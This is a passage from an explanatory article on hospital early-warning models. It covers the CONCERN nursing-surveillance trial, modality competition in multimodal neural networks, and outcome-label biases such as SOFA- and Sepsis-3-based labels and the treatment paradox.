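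The comparison slightly favors the combined model because the researchers trained it on patient data, whereas MEWS kept its standard points and a fixed alarm threshold. So part of the improvement may come from the training rather than from the nurses. The time window probably also makes the task easier, because patients who will leave in 12 hours are mostly recovering and need fewer checks. In intensive care, a doctor's order or a protocol may be what prompts a measurement.

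Staff recorded an average of 37.5 heart rate readings for patients who got worse and 24.7 for the others, with similar differences for blood pressure, temperature and breathing. But both groups averaged 1.3 notes, so the number of notes didn't distinguish them. The study didn't examine what the notes said.

### CONCERN, a warning system built on nurses' behavior

CONCERN is the most thoroughly tested attempt to put nurses' worry into a decision aid. It mostly counts nurses' actions rather than reading what they write, even though its name is short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses).

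Rossetti and colleagues list the inputs of version 2.0. Fifteen count actions over the previous 12 hours, including how often nurses measured each vital sign, commented on a reading, wrote a note, gave a drug that the patient gets only when needed, or withheld a scheduled one. The model counts each action separately at common and uncommon hours, and four more inputs give the time. It does not use the values of the vital signs, so a heart rate of 70 and one of 140 count the same. Another 21 inputs come from the text of nursing notes and record whether a note mentions particular topics, such as chest pain, an abnormal mental state or "general concern".

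The model is listed as version 1.5 in the supplement to the later trial, so its inputs may not match this list exactly. Rossetti gives two examples of what the trial's model was designed to detect. A nurse might check vital signs every two hours on a unit whose policy requires it every six, or withhold metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is hovering around 60 when it is normally about 90. In both cases, the record shows the nurse's judgment without any free text.

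Suppose the nurse on the fictional ward takes an extra set of vital signs at 2 a.m. and another at 3. Normal readings wouldn't raise the MEWS score, but their unusual timing would raise the CONCERN score. CONCERN would also count the nurse's note as written at an unusual hour. It might register "quieter than usual" as an abnormal mental state, if the software recognized the phrase. "Left dinner untouched" doesn't obviously fit any of the 21 topics.

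Every hour, CONCERN turns its estimate into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see at login. Clicking on the icon shows which factors raised the score. The nurse already knows that the patient's condition is worrying, so the icon is mainly for other staff, who rarely look at this kind of nursing documentation, according to Rossetti et al. CONCERN therefore addresses the discounting of this documentation in hospital practice as much as in software.

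CONCERN's developers also report that it gives a warning 42 hours earlier than other scores. They calculated likelihood ratios for a high score at different times before a patient got worse. A high CONCERN score 48 hours ahead was about as informative as a high score on MEWS, or on the similar National Early Warning Score, six hours ahead. The 42 hours is the gap between those two times, and it doesn't mean that CONCERN flagged the average patient 42 hours sooner. The figure comes from this earlier analysis of past records, although Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* presents the early detection as a finding of the trial.

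The same analysis suggests that CONCERN captures information beyond vital signs. In a model with all three scores, a high CONCERN score multiplied the hazard, or momentary risk, of a bad event by 6.69. High scores on the other two multiplied it by 1.74 and 1.59.

### The CONCERN trial

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested whether patients do better when staff can see the score. They randomized hospital units rather than individual patients, since a nurse who saw one patient's score might treat the next patient differently. The trial took place at four hospitals in two health systems in the northeastern United States and ran for a year at each system, between October 2020 and October 2022. Staff on 37 units saw the score, and staff on another 37 gave usual care without it. The analysis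 covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in hospice or palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders.

| Outcome | Score shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778) |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.914 (0.902 to 0.926) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861 to 0.993) |
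| Cardiopulmonary arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 (0.658 to 1.080) |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093 to 1.426) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2,544 | 2,234 | 0.986 (0.929 to 1.047) |

The risk of death was 35.6% lower with the score. In absolute terms, 0.55% of patients died with the score and 0.95% without it, which NEJM Journal Watch converts to one death prevented for every 250 patients. The differences in arrests and readmissions were small enough to be due to chance.

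The researchers also report that stays were 11.2% shorter, and most accounts of the trial repeat this figure. But the ratio printed next to it, 0.914, gives a reduction of 8.6%, as do the unadjusted averages of 157.9 and 172.7 hours, so 8.6% is the safer figure to quote.

Unanticipated transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%. The researchers interpret this as a benefit because doctors who learn of a problem earlier can transfer the patient in time, and the lower mortality fits that explanation. Some of the extra transfers may still have been unnecessary. Gleason raises this possibility when she asks UCSF CODEX's interviewer whether a patient rescued so early would ever have needed rescuing, which can't be determined from the trial for any single patient.

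The transfers also complicate the count of deaths. The researchers describe the 181 and 265 as patients for whom death was the first bad event in the analysis. If that excludes people who died after an unanticipated transfer, a system that causes more transfers would reduce the number of counted deaths even if it saved nobody. Those deaths appear to have been counted, however, because a footnote mentions only discharge as a reason to stop following a patient. A count of all deaths, including those after a transfer, would remove the ambiguity.

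Patients moving between units were another difficulty. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, so a patient could move from a ward with the score to an intensive care unit without it, die there, and be counted under usual care. The usual-care group had 12 of the 21 intensive care units, and its patients had slightly more long-term illnesses. The analysis adjusted for both differences. Randomization still makes this far better evidence than a comparison of hospitals before and after they install a warning system, but a reduction of a third is large for an icon on a screen, so replication elsewhere would be useful.

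According to Casey (2025), in *How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, some adult hospitals in the US were using CONCERN by June 2025. A version for children's hospitals lost its federal grant early in the third year, but the American Nurses Foundation is funding related work in pediatric settings with fewer resources.

### How much of CONCERN comes from the notes

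CONCERN works from metadata, such as the time and type of each nursing entry, and gets only "a small additional signal" from mentions of concern in the notes, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025). Press accounts often give the impression that it reads nurses' notes and acts on what they say. Columbia's press release calls it a tool that analyzes "nurses' data and notes", and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* describes an algorithm that uses "nursing surveillance notes and data patterns". These descriptions are less precise but not false, since some inputs do come from the text.

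The trial doesn't show how much that small signal matters. It compared units that saw the complete score with units that saw none, and the first group also received training, posters and pocket cards. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would need an ablation, such as running CONCERN on the same patients with and without its 21 text inputs and comparing the predictions. If the predictions differed enough to matter, a trial could test whether the text also helps patients.

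The trial therefore supports a narrower claim than its publicity makes. Nurses notice things that matter before the vital signs change, and hospitals can act on them if software shows them the nurses' behavior. It is still unclear whether nurses' written notes add information that their behavior doesn't reveal. A count of extra checks can show that a nurse is worried, but it can't distinguish a patient who has gone quiet from one whose leg has started to swell, and who needs different care.

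Behavior is also an unreliable substitute for words. The model will treat a nurse who is worried but too busy for extra checks as unconcerned. If monitors begin to send readings straight into the record, fewer entries will reflect a nurse's decision, although Rossetti and colleagues expect that nurses would then add more comments. Nurses who know that extra entries turn the icon yellow may also make entries for that purpose. Gleason thinks this could be good because it would give nurses a way to show their worry. But it would also change the relationship between entries and outcomes that the model learned from older records.

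### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have also seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the chance that the county will later remove the child from home. The tool calculates the score from administrative records, such as earlier contact with child welfare services and time in the county jail. It doesn't use the allegation the screener has just heard, so a report of a broken arm and a report of a messy kitchen produce the same score for the same family.

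For a time, a software fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs and display wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They were evidently using information other than the score. It may have come from the call, but screeners could also look up the family's records, so the study doesn't show how much the allegation contributed.

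Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched workers make these decisions and interviewed them. The workers relied on case details that the model didn't have, and adjusted for what they believed it could and couldn't take into account. They also saw a mismatch in purpose, since the tool predicts events up to two years away while a screener has to judge whether a child is safe now. Some felt pressure from the organization not to disagree with the score too often.

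Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between its investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20%. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9%. In interviews, workers attributed the smaller gap to looking at the whole situation and correcting for the tool's limits. The smaller gap doesn't by itself show that their decisions were more accurate.

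The county was still using the tool in January 2023, when the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities.

Screeners could compensate for the missing allegation because they had taken the call. A doctor looking at a list of risk scores may not have opened the nurse's note. If the score leaves the note out, the doctor has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

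## Why jointly trained models lean on the cleaner input

A fusion model that receives the nurse's note may still learn to ignore it. Developers usually train such a model jointly, adjusting the vital-sign encoder and the text encoder at the same time to reduce a single measure of error. If the vital signs are easier to learn from, the model can use them to reduce the error before the text encoder has learned much, and the training signal for the text then weakens.

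### How one input crowds out the other

Suppose the ward's fusion model adds two numbers, one from each encoder, and converts the sum into a risk. Both encoders start with random settings, and the first estimates are close to 50% for every patient. For a patient who got worse, the outcome counts as 1, so the error is about 0.5. The training algorithm changes each encoder in proportion to that error.

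A heart rate means much the same thing in every record, so the encoder for vital signs soon learns to identify many of the patients who got worse. Once it has raised the estimated risk for one of them from 50% to 98%, the error for that patient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.02, and the patient's record changes the text encoder only 1/25 as much as it did at the start. By then, the text encoder may have hardly begun to distinguish "quieter than usual" from "slept well". Patients who got worse despite normal vital signs still provide a strong training signal, but they are a minority, and a large network can fit their outcomes by memorizing quirks in their numbers instead of learning from their notes.

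*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proved that joint training can fail in this way. The proof uses a simplified network that has one encoder per modality, adds up the encoders' outputs and sorts cases into categories. In a small share of cases, one modality contains too little information and the other should help. An encoder trained alone learns its modality well and fails only on those cases. In joint training, one encoder learns the features of a given category while the other stays close to its random starting point until the training error has almost disappeared. The network still classifies every training case correctly, so developers can't detect the problem from the training error.

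Small differences at the start can decide which encoder learns. Early in training, the rate at which an encoder learns a feature is proportional to at least the square of how well it already detects that feature. If two encoders start at 0.010 and 0.011 and grow in proportion to the square, the first has reached only about 0.1 when the second reaches 1, so a 10% head start has become a tenfold lead. A stronger signal also speeds up growth, which is why the encoder with the cleaner input tends to get ahead. But the starting values are random, so even a much weaker modality has some chance of becoming the one the model relies on for a category.

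In this theory, the joint network's error rate is roughly an average of the two single-modality error rates, weighted by how often each modality wins. If vital signs alone fail on 5% of cases, notes alone fail on 15%, and vital signs win 80% of the time, the joint network fails on 7% of cases, which is worse than using vital signs alone. A network that used both inputs properly would fail only where both inputs fail, which is 0.75% of cases if the failures are independent.

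Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a network to classify items from images and text. The joint network did worse than the best network trained on a single modality. For categories such as "fabric" and "business", its image encoder's accuracy fell to zero, and for some other categories the text encoder got worse. The proof covers networks that learn both encoders from scratch and combine them near the end, but not models with pretrained text encoders, such as several of the intensive-care models below.

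### Easy to learn is not the same as informative

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed that a network comes to rely on whichever modality it learns from fastest and then stops learning from the other. One of their networks recognized hand gestures from color images and a depth sensor, with a branch for each. The color branch's accuracy fell by 63% when cut off from the depth data, while the depth branch's accuracy fell by only 1% when cut off from the color images.

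The color images might have had nothing to add, so this imbalance doesn't prove that the network neglected them. Better evidence is that the network did better on new cases in three datasets, including the gestures, when Wu and colleagues made it learn from both modalities at a more even pace. Some later work treats the imbalance as an established problem. For example, *Multiscale Adaptive Conflict-Balancing Model For Multimedia Deepfake Detection* (2025) adjusts training so that no modality dominates.

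*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the outcome from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. The researchers trained models on artificial data with two features and found that networks relied too heavily on the more available but less predictive feature. Linear models were relatively free of this bias, but a single hidden layer was enough to produce it. On the ward, a low blood pressure is highly available, but a network needs many examples to learn what "quieter than usual" means, even if the phrase predicts more about patients whose blood pressure is normal.

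### A worked example

Let the outcome y be the sum of x1, which the monitor measures, and x2, which the nurse notices. The two are independent and each has a variance of 1, so both deserve a weight of 1. The text encoder, however, delivers x2 at half its scale. A linear model could compensate by doubling the weight on the encoder's output, but developers often add a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. With a penalty of 0.25 per sample, training minimizes:

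average of (y − w1 × x1 − w2 × x2/2)² + 0.25 × (w1² + w2²)

The solution is w1 = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and w2 = 0.5/(0.25 + 0.25) = 1. Because the encoder has halved x2, the effective weight on x2 is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An input scaled by s has an effective weight of s²/(s² + penalty), so the penalty shrinks the effective weight more when s is smaller.

A model trained on the text alone would also give x2 an effective weight of 0.5. The note's evidence strength is therefore too low, but its integration weight is 1. A tester who only compared the model's response to the note with and without the monitor would miss this bias.

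The table shows how the effective weights depend on training. The last two rows assume that training stops when x1 reaches 0.95.

| Training | Effective weight of x1 | Effective weight of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.25 per sample | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Same total penalty, four times as much data | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| No penalty, trained to the end | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No penalty, shallow linear model stopped early | 0.95 | 0.53 |
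| No penalty, deep linear model stopped early | 0.95 | 0.06 |

More data removes the bias only if the total penalty stays fixed. If the penalty grows with the data, the weights remain 0.8 and 0.5 however many patients the developers add. Without a penalty, both weights eventually reach 1, but the weight on x2 takes longer.

How much longer x2 takes to learn depends on the model's depth. A shallow linear model multiplies each input by a single weight, and the weight on x2 approaches its target at a quarter of the speed of the weight on x1. The deep model in the table multiplies each input by two weights in a row, both starting at about 0.03. It can make the same predictions as the shallow model, but *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that deep linear networks learn with significantly different dynamics. Each weight changes at a rate that depends on the size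 of the other weight in its chain, so learning starts very slowly and then accelerates. It accelerates first for the stronger input, x1, and for a while the network relies almost entirely on that input.

Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024) calculated how long this single-modality phase lasts in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*. The phase lasts longer when the network combines its inputs at a later layer. If the network has more weights than its training data can determine, a long phase can leave a permanent bias.

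Overlapping inputs can also make the bias permanent. If the monitor and the note both report the same quantity, and the note again arrives at half scale, the data can't determine how to divide the weight between them. Trained from zero until no error remains, the shallow model gives the monitor 0.80 and the note 0.20. The deep model, starting from the same small weights as before, gives them 0.98 and 0.02. This fits *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, which reports that networks in which each input has its own chain of weights favor solutions that use few inputs.

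Neither split does any harm while the monitor works. But if the monitor fails and shows an average reading, the note will barely change the deep model's output. More training won't fix this, and more data will help only if it includes cases where the two sources disagree.

### Fusion models in intensive care

Whether notes improve a fusion model depends a lot on which notes it gets. Husmann, Yèche and colleagues (2022) studied this in *On the Importance of Clinical Notes in Multi-modal Learning for EHR Data*, using intensive-care records from MIMIC-III. Their model predicted every hour whether a patient would die within the next 24 hours. They hid each patient's last note from the model because it might mention the death. The model's AUPRC was 0.317 with measurements alone, 0.192 with notes alone, and 0.397 with both.

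Husmann and colleagues then added the types of note one at a time. Nursing notes and radiology reports produced the improvement, while physicians' notes produced none. They attribute this to physicians often summarizing data that the model already has, whereas the other two types add context. A low weight on a physician's summary may therefore be correct, even in a model that has learned to use text well.

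The fusion model in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, described earlier, had an AUROC of 0.786 with text and 0.760 without it. Its "clinical notes" were all radiology reports. The model reused the same text embedding for every hourly prediction during a stay, and 33.6% of stays had no report at all. Such text could hardly distinguish patients who would get worse in the next 24 hours from those who would get worse the day after. The model's near-chance result on text alone is therefore weak evidence about nursing notes.

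The gain from adding text is also hard to interpret. A radiology report might be useful only in combination with measurements, such as when a finding of pneumonia changes what a falling oxygen level means. But the model's inputs also included a flag for whether the stay had any notes, and doctors may order more scans for sicker patients. If the version without text lacked that flag, some of the gain may have come from the existence of a report rather than its words. An ablation that removed the text but kept the flag would show how much the words contributed.

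Both versions of the model performed best on validation data after only two passes through the training data, then began to overfit. In the worked example, stopping early favored the input that the model learned first. The same could have happened here, although each pass covered about four million samples, so the model had far more opportunity to learn from the text than in the worked example.

### Why appending an embedding often fails

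A common way to add notes to an existing model is to embed the text separately and append the result to the model's summary of the numbers just before the final prediction. Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *MILM* with five models designed for irregular series of laboratory results. The models predicted death in the hospital and length of stay from the first 24 hours of intensive care data, and each task had two performance measures.

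Appending the text improved 13 of the 20 results on MIMIC-IV but fewer than half on eICU, a database from many US hospitals. Many of the changes were smaller than the variation between training runs. The best of the five models on MIMIC-IV did slightly worse with the text on all four of its results there. The text itself probably explains part of the difference between the databases, since eICU's is mostly templated care-plan entries.

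The fusion method came from *Time-IMM* (2025), a benchmark of nine datasets from fields such as finance, air quality and medicine. Adding text reduced forecasting error on these datasets by 6.71% on average, and by up to 38.38% where the text was highly informative. But a model that combines the note with the numbers only at the end has little opportunity to interpret a remark in light of the laboratory result just before it. Such a model also resembles the late-fusion networks in which theory predicts the strongest competition between inputs.

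Chung and colleagues instead gave a language model with about four billion parameters all the laboratory results and notes in chronological order, and trained it to predict the outcome. It outperformed all the models with appended embeddings. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fusion method, because the language model also had general knowledge from its earlier training.

Their experiments also showed that a model can neglect the times at which staff order tests and write notes. These times carry information, as in CONCERN, but the signal is subtler than the contents of the entries. To see whether the model had learned it, the researchers removed the contents and left only the time and type of each entry. On MIMIC-IV, the model trained directly on complete records then predicted no better than the original language model, which had no medical training. A version that first trained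 on the times alone did much better, so the signal could be learned.

With complete records, learning the times first raised the AUROC for predicting deaths on MIMIC-IV only from 0.808 to 0.813. The gain was larger, from 0.792 to 0.803, when the most recent results were still pending and the model had only the record that staff had ordered them. Neglecting an input may reduce accuracy only slightly as long as the dominant input is available, so the problem is easy to miss in an ordinary accuracy test.

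### When the measurements are old

A model should rely more on a recent note when its measurements are old, because they are then a less reliable guide to the patient's current state. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) presents a model that does this. It uses measurements, nursing notes and diagnostic reports to recommend treatment for sepsis every four hours during the first three days in intensive care. The paper tests the model on 15,415 stays from MIMIC-III.

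The scores below, which are not AUROCs, appear to estimate how well patients would do under the model's recommendations, and higher is better.

| Time since last measurement | Share of decisions | Without nursing notes | With nursing notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 31.8% | 0.612 | 0.638 | 4.2% |
| 1 to 2 hours | 27.4% | 0.584 | 0.629 | 7.7% |
| 2 to 4 hours | 24.1% | 0.551 | 0.617 | 12.0% |
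| Over 4 hours | 16.7% | 0.498 | 0.604 | 21.3% |

Without notes, the score falls by 0.114 between the freshest and the oldest measurements. Adding notes reduces that drop to 0.034, so they make up for most of the information lost as the measurements age.

The model's attention, the share of weight it assigns to each kind of input, shifted in the same direction. When measurements were up to an hour old, the model assigned 0.64 of its attention to the structured data and 0.21 to nursing notes. When they were more than four hours old, the shares were 0.22 and 0.58. Attention doesn't prove that an input changed the recommendation, but the scores show the same shift.

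The model also gave less weight to old notes. A part of the network called a gate controls how much the text can change the combined result, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate's value averaged 0.81 for notes up to two hours old and 0.24 for notes more than eight hours old. It was also higher when a note described a worsening patient (0.79) than a stable one (0.41).

Liang and colleagues designed the model to make these adjustments. It receives the time since each measurement and gradually moves old values toward the average for all patients. A fusion model that only carries the last heart rate forward cannot distinguish a five-minute-old reading from a five-hour-old one. The results therefore show that a model can learn to shift weight toward notes, but not that ordinary fusion models do.

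The comparison has other weaknesses. Staff measure sicker patients more often, so patients with long gaps between measurements probably differ from the rest. The scores are estimated from past records, and nobody has tried the recommendations on patients. The model's predictions of later deaths are easier to interpret. Nursing notes raised the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.882, while radiology and microbiology reports raised it only to 0.869.

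Nurses wrote 31.6% of the notes in this dataset at night. Of those, 24.6% described an acute change, compared with 8.3% of daytime notes, so a nurse who writes at night is evidently more likely to have seen something. Old measurements are more common on general wards, so a fusion model there might gain more from nursing notes than this one did.

### When text dominates instead

Some researchers expect models to favor text over measurements. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, argues that joint training pulls a model's representation of a patient toward whichever modality dominates the training objective. One example is richly expressive clinical text paired with sparse physiological signals. The weaker modality can become "functionally decorative", meaning the network still processes it but it contributes little information. Zheng bases this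 argument on earlier research and on how such models train, and doesn't measure how often clinical text dominates.

Wu and colleagues cite evidence from outside medicine that models can favor text over images. In these studies, many networks built to answer written questions about pictures ignored the picture and relied on patterns linking the question's wording to the usual answer. Text was the easier input here, because a question about the color of a banana can usually be answered without the picture.

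These findings are compatible with the theory, which predicts that a model will lean on whichever input reduces its error first, numerical or not. In the study by Husmann and colleagues, how useful each input was depended on the task. For predicting death within 24 hours, measurements alone did far better than notes alone. For identifying which of 25 conditions a patient had, the notes-only model averaged an AUROC of 0.778 and the measurements-only model 0.741. An older measurements-only model reached 0.776, though, so the two inputs were about equally useful for that task. A note may name a patient's condition outright, while a model has to infer it from laboratory values.

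How much a model relies on each input also depends on its design. Measurements have more influence when they arrive every hour and the text is a single fixed embedding added at the end of the network. Text is likely to have more influence when a large pretrained language model processes the whole record and most of that record is text. Language models prompted to weigh a report against measurements, without any training on the task, are a separate case with their own biases.

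The 2 a.m. note falls somewhere in between. It is short, and few patients have one like it, so it would be hard to train a network to use it from the ward's records. But the last vital signs may be hours old by then, so the note would likely be useful to a network that tracks how old those readings are.

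## Outcome labels that favour the sensors

A fusion model learns to use the nurse's note only as far as it helps predict the label, the outcome recorded for each past patient. Everyone on the fictional ward has so far agreed on who "got worse", but in a real dataset somebody has to define it, and developers often use a formula based on laboratory values, blood pressure and other fixed fields. The measurements then predict the label partly because they help define it.

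### How a formula decides who got worse

A common choice in intensive care is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It scores the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys from 0 to 4 each (*Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*). The liver score depends only on bilirubin, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) lists the thresholds in milligrams per deciliter: up to 1.2 scores 0, up to 1.9 scores 1, up to 5.9 scores 2, up to 11.9 scores 3, and anything higher scores 4.

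The Sepsis-3 definition, which many prediction models use as their label, combines SOFA with a suspected infection. Hospital records rarely state when a doctor began to suspect one, so software infers the time from orders for antibiotics and for cultures of blood or other fluids. In *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions*, Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues (2022) then looked for a SOFA score of at least 2 between 48 hours before that time and 24 hours after it. Other labels leave out the infection. For example, the MIMIC-DOS benchmark in *CARE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a patient as getting worse if SOFA rises by at least 2 points within 12 hours.

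A rise in bilirubin from 1.2 to 2.0 is enough for those 2 points, while a rise from 2.0 to 5.9 adds nothing. Leaving a meal uneaten adds nothing either. SOFA does include one human observation, the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which staff rate how a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. But a patient who is quieter than usual and still answers questions correctly gets full marks. Pain and fear don't count. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the updated version, SOFA 2.0, treats delirium treatment as a sign of brain dysfunction. Confusion can therefore affect the label if it leads to a prescription, even if the nurse's description of it has no effect.

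### Predicting a score from its own ingredients

Hagmann and colleagues tested how much a model gains when its inputs include the measurements that define its label. They used records of 620 patients from a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany, and a model that fits a separate curve to each input and adds the curves up. With four laboratory values related to the liver score, the model explained 26% of the variation in that score. Adding bilirubin, which defines the score, raised this to 100% and flattened the curves for the other four inputs.

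A neural network with 43 inputs, including bilirubin, predicted the liver score with 97% accuracy. When the researchers replaced every bilirubin value with the average, the network predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about what it would get by always predicting 0. It had learned almost nothing from the other inputs that could replace bilirubin. It would probably also have made little use of a nurse's remark that the patient's skin had turned yellow, although that remark is good evidence of liver trouble and might be the only evidence while the laboratory result is pending.

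Suspected infection was the dominant input for Sepsis-3. Adding it raised the explained variation from 6% to 98% and flattened the curve for SOFA, because only 522 of the 28,122 observations with an infection had a SOFA score below 2. In this unit, the label mostly recorded whether doctors suspected an infection. A label built from structured fields doesn't always favour instruments, since some of those fields record a person's judgment.

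These experiments reconstructed a patient's current score, which is easier than forecasting. Hagmann and colleagues expect the same problem in forecasts because measurements change slowly and datasets often carry the last value forward. That is plausible, but today's bilirubin doesn't determine tomorrow's, so the advantage should shrink as the forecast period gets longer.

### When a correct warning counts as a false alarm

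In the earlier ward example, 50 of the 1,000 patients get worse. Nurses write notes of concern about 30 of those 50 and about 95 of the other 950, so a note has a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose the formula registers only 25 of the 50 and misses the other 25, who are in severe pain or have become withdrawn. Nurses wrote notes about 10 of the patients it registers and 20 of those it misses.

Under the label, nurses wrote notes about 10 of the 25 patients counted as getting worse (40%) and 115 of the 975 counted as not getting worse (11.8%). The ratio of these rates falls to 3.4, and 20 correct warnings count as false alarms in training. More data won't fix this, and if a developer tests the model against the same label, it will appear to weigh the notes correctly.

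Formulas and doctors can disagree substantially about who has sepsis. In the Mannheim unit, senior doctors recorded every day whether they thought each patient had it. Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, proposed using these judgments as labels that don't depend on a formula. Agreement between pairs of doctors was 0.94, where 1 is perfect, but agreement between the doctors' labels and computed Sepsis-3 labels was only 0.34 on a similar scale. In the later analysis by Lindner and colleagues, the computed labels identified around 70% of the sepsis that doctors had diagnosed, and about 55% when the task was to detect its onset.

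Even a perfect sepsis label would leave out some very sick patients. Lindner and colleagues found that 19.5% of patients whose worst diagnosis was a body-wide inflammatory reaction without sepsis died in intensive care, compared with 5.9% of those whose worst diagnosis was sepsis or severe sepsis. A nurse's worry about a patient in the first group would be justified even though the patient did not have sepsis.

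A correct warning can also be scored as an error because it came too early. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. If a model's label covers only the next six hours, a nurse's correct warning seven hours ahead counts as a false alarm.

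### When help prevents the outcome

A warning can also look wrong because staff acted on it and prevented the patient from deteriorating. Suppose nurses are concerned about 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40% of those 100 would deteriorate, compared with 4% of the other 900, a risk ratio of 10. If the nurses call a doctor for all 100 and treatment halves their risk to 20%, the risk ratio in the records will be 5, even though the nurses identified the same patients.

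| Effect of the help | Risk with concern | Risk without concern | Risk ratio | Apparent false alarms per 100 concerns | AUROC of concern alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 40% | 4% | 10 | 60 | 0.73 |
| Risk halved | 20% | 4% | 5 | 80 | 0.64 |
| Risk cut by 90% | 4% | 4% | 1 | 96 | 0.50 |

In the last row, concern looks worthless because the response to it is so effective. Medical researchers call this a treatment paradox. It affects measurements too, since a very low blood pressure reading also brings a doctor to the bedside. The source that prompts more effective help loses more of its apparent value.

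The choice of outcome can reverse the bias. If the label is transfer to intensive care, the nurse's call may itself cause the transfer, as may have happened with the worry scores described earlier. In the CONCERN trial, deaths fell while transfers rose, so the same worry could look less predictive if the label is death and more predictive if it is transfer.

The 20% figure is accurate as long as nurses keep calling and doctors keep coming. It becomes dangerous when staff use this lower estimate to decide whom to treat. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, describe the extreme case, in which hospitals always treat a high-risk group in time. The training records then contain no bad outcomes for this group, and the model learns that the group's symptoms are safe. A hospital that relied on the score alone to decide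 whom to treat would leave these patients untreated.

Evidence from real patients is less direct. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the Epic sepsis model in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients met the study's sepsis criteria in 3,766 of the stays, and in 84.8% of those, staff had already ordered a treatment or test suggesting they suspected sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.87 with all predictions up to discharge, 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria, and 0.47, no better than chance, with only those from before the first such order. Earlier predictions were also based on less data, which the researchers tried to account for in further analyses.

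This shows that clinicians often act before the label turns positive, and that a model can get much of its apparent skill from their actions. It doesn't show how many patients avoided the label because somebody acted early, since the records list those patients as never having had sepsis.

Relying on clinicians' actions creates another problem when those actions vary in reliability. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) works through an artificial case in which a model always assigns 75% probability to the outcome the clinician's action implies. The published error figures correspond to actions that are right 90% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. The model's probability is off by 15 percentage points in both groups, and in the less reliable group the model does worse than one that always predicts 50%.

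### Methods against the treatment effect

The most direct remedy is to observe what happens without the intervention. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) consider pausing an intervention, or randomizing it and testing the model only on patients who didn't get it. That is feasible for a phone call after discharge, one of their examples, but it would be unethical to randomize whether a doctor comes when a nurse is worried. Another approach gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. It needs some chance variation in who gets treated, so it can't work if staff respond to every note of concern.

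When a randomized trial is possible, Chen and colleagues also use its treated patients to compare models. They estimate each patient's risk without treatment and how much the treatment changes it, then reweight the treated group to resemble an untreated one. In tests on artificial and real data, this method picked the better model more often than using the untreated group alone.

They also show mathematically that if treatment prevents the outcome and developers ignore the treatment, a model looks worse the more it predicts high risk for the patients who benefit most. Nurses' notes may well identify such patients. A developer comparing a model that uses notes with one that doesn't could then choose the wrong one.

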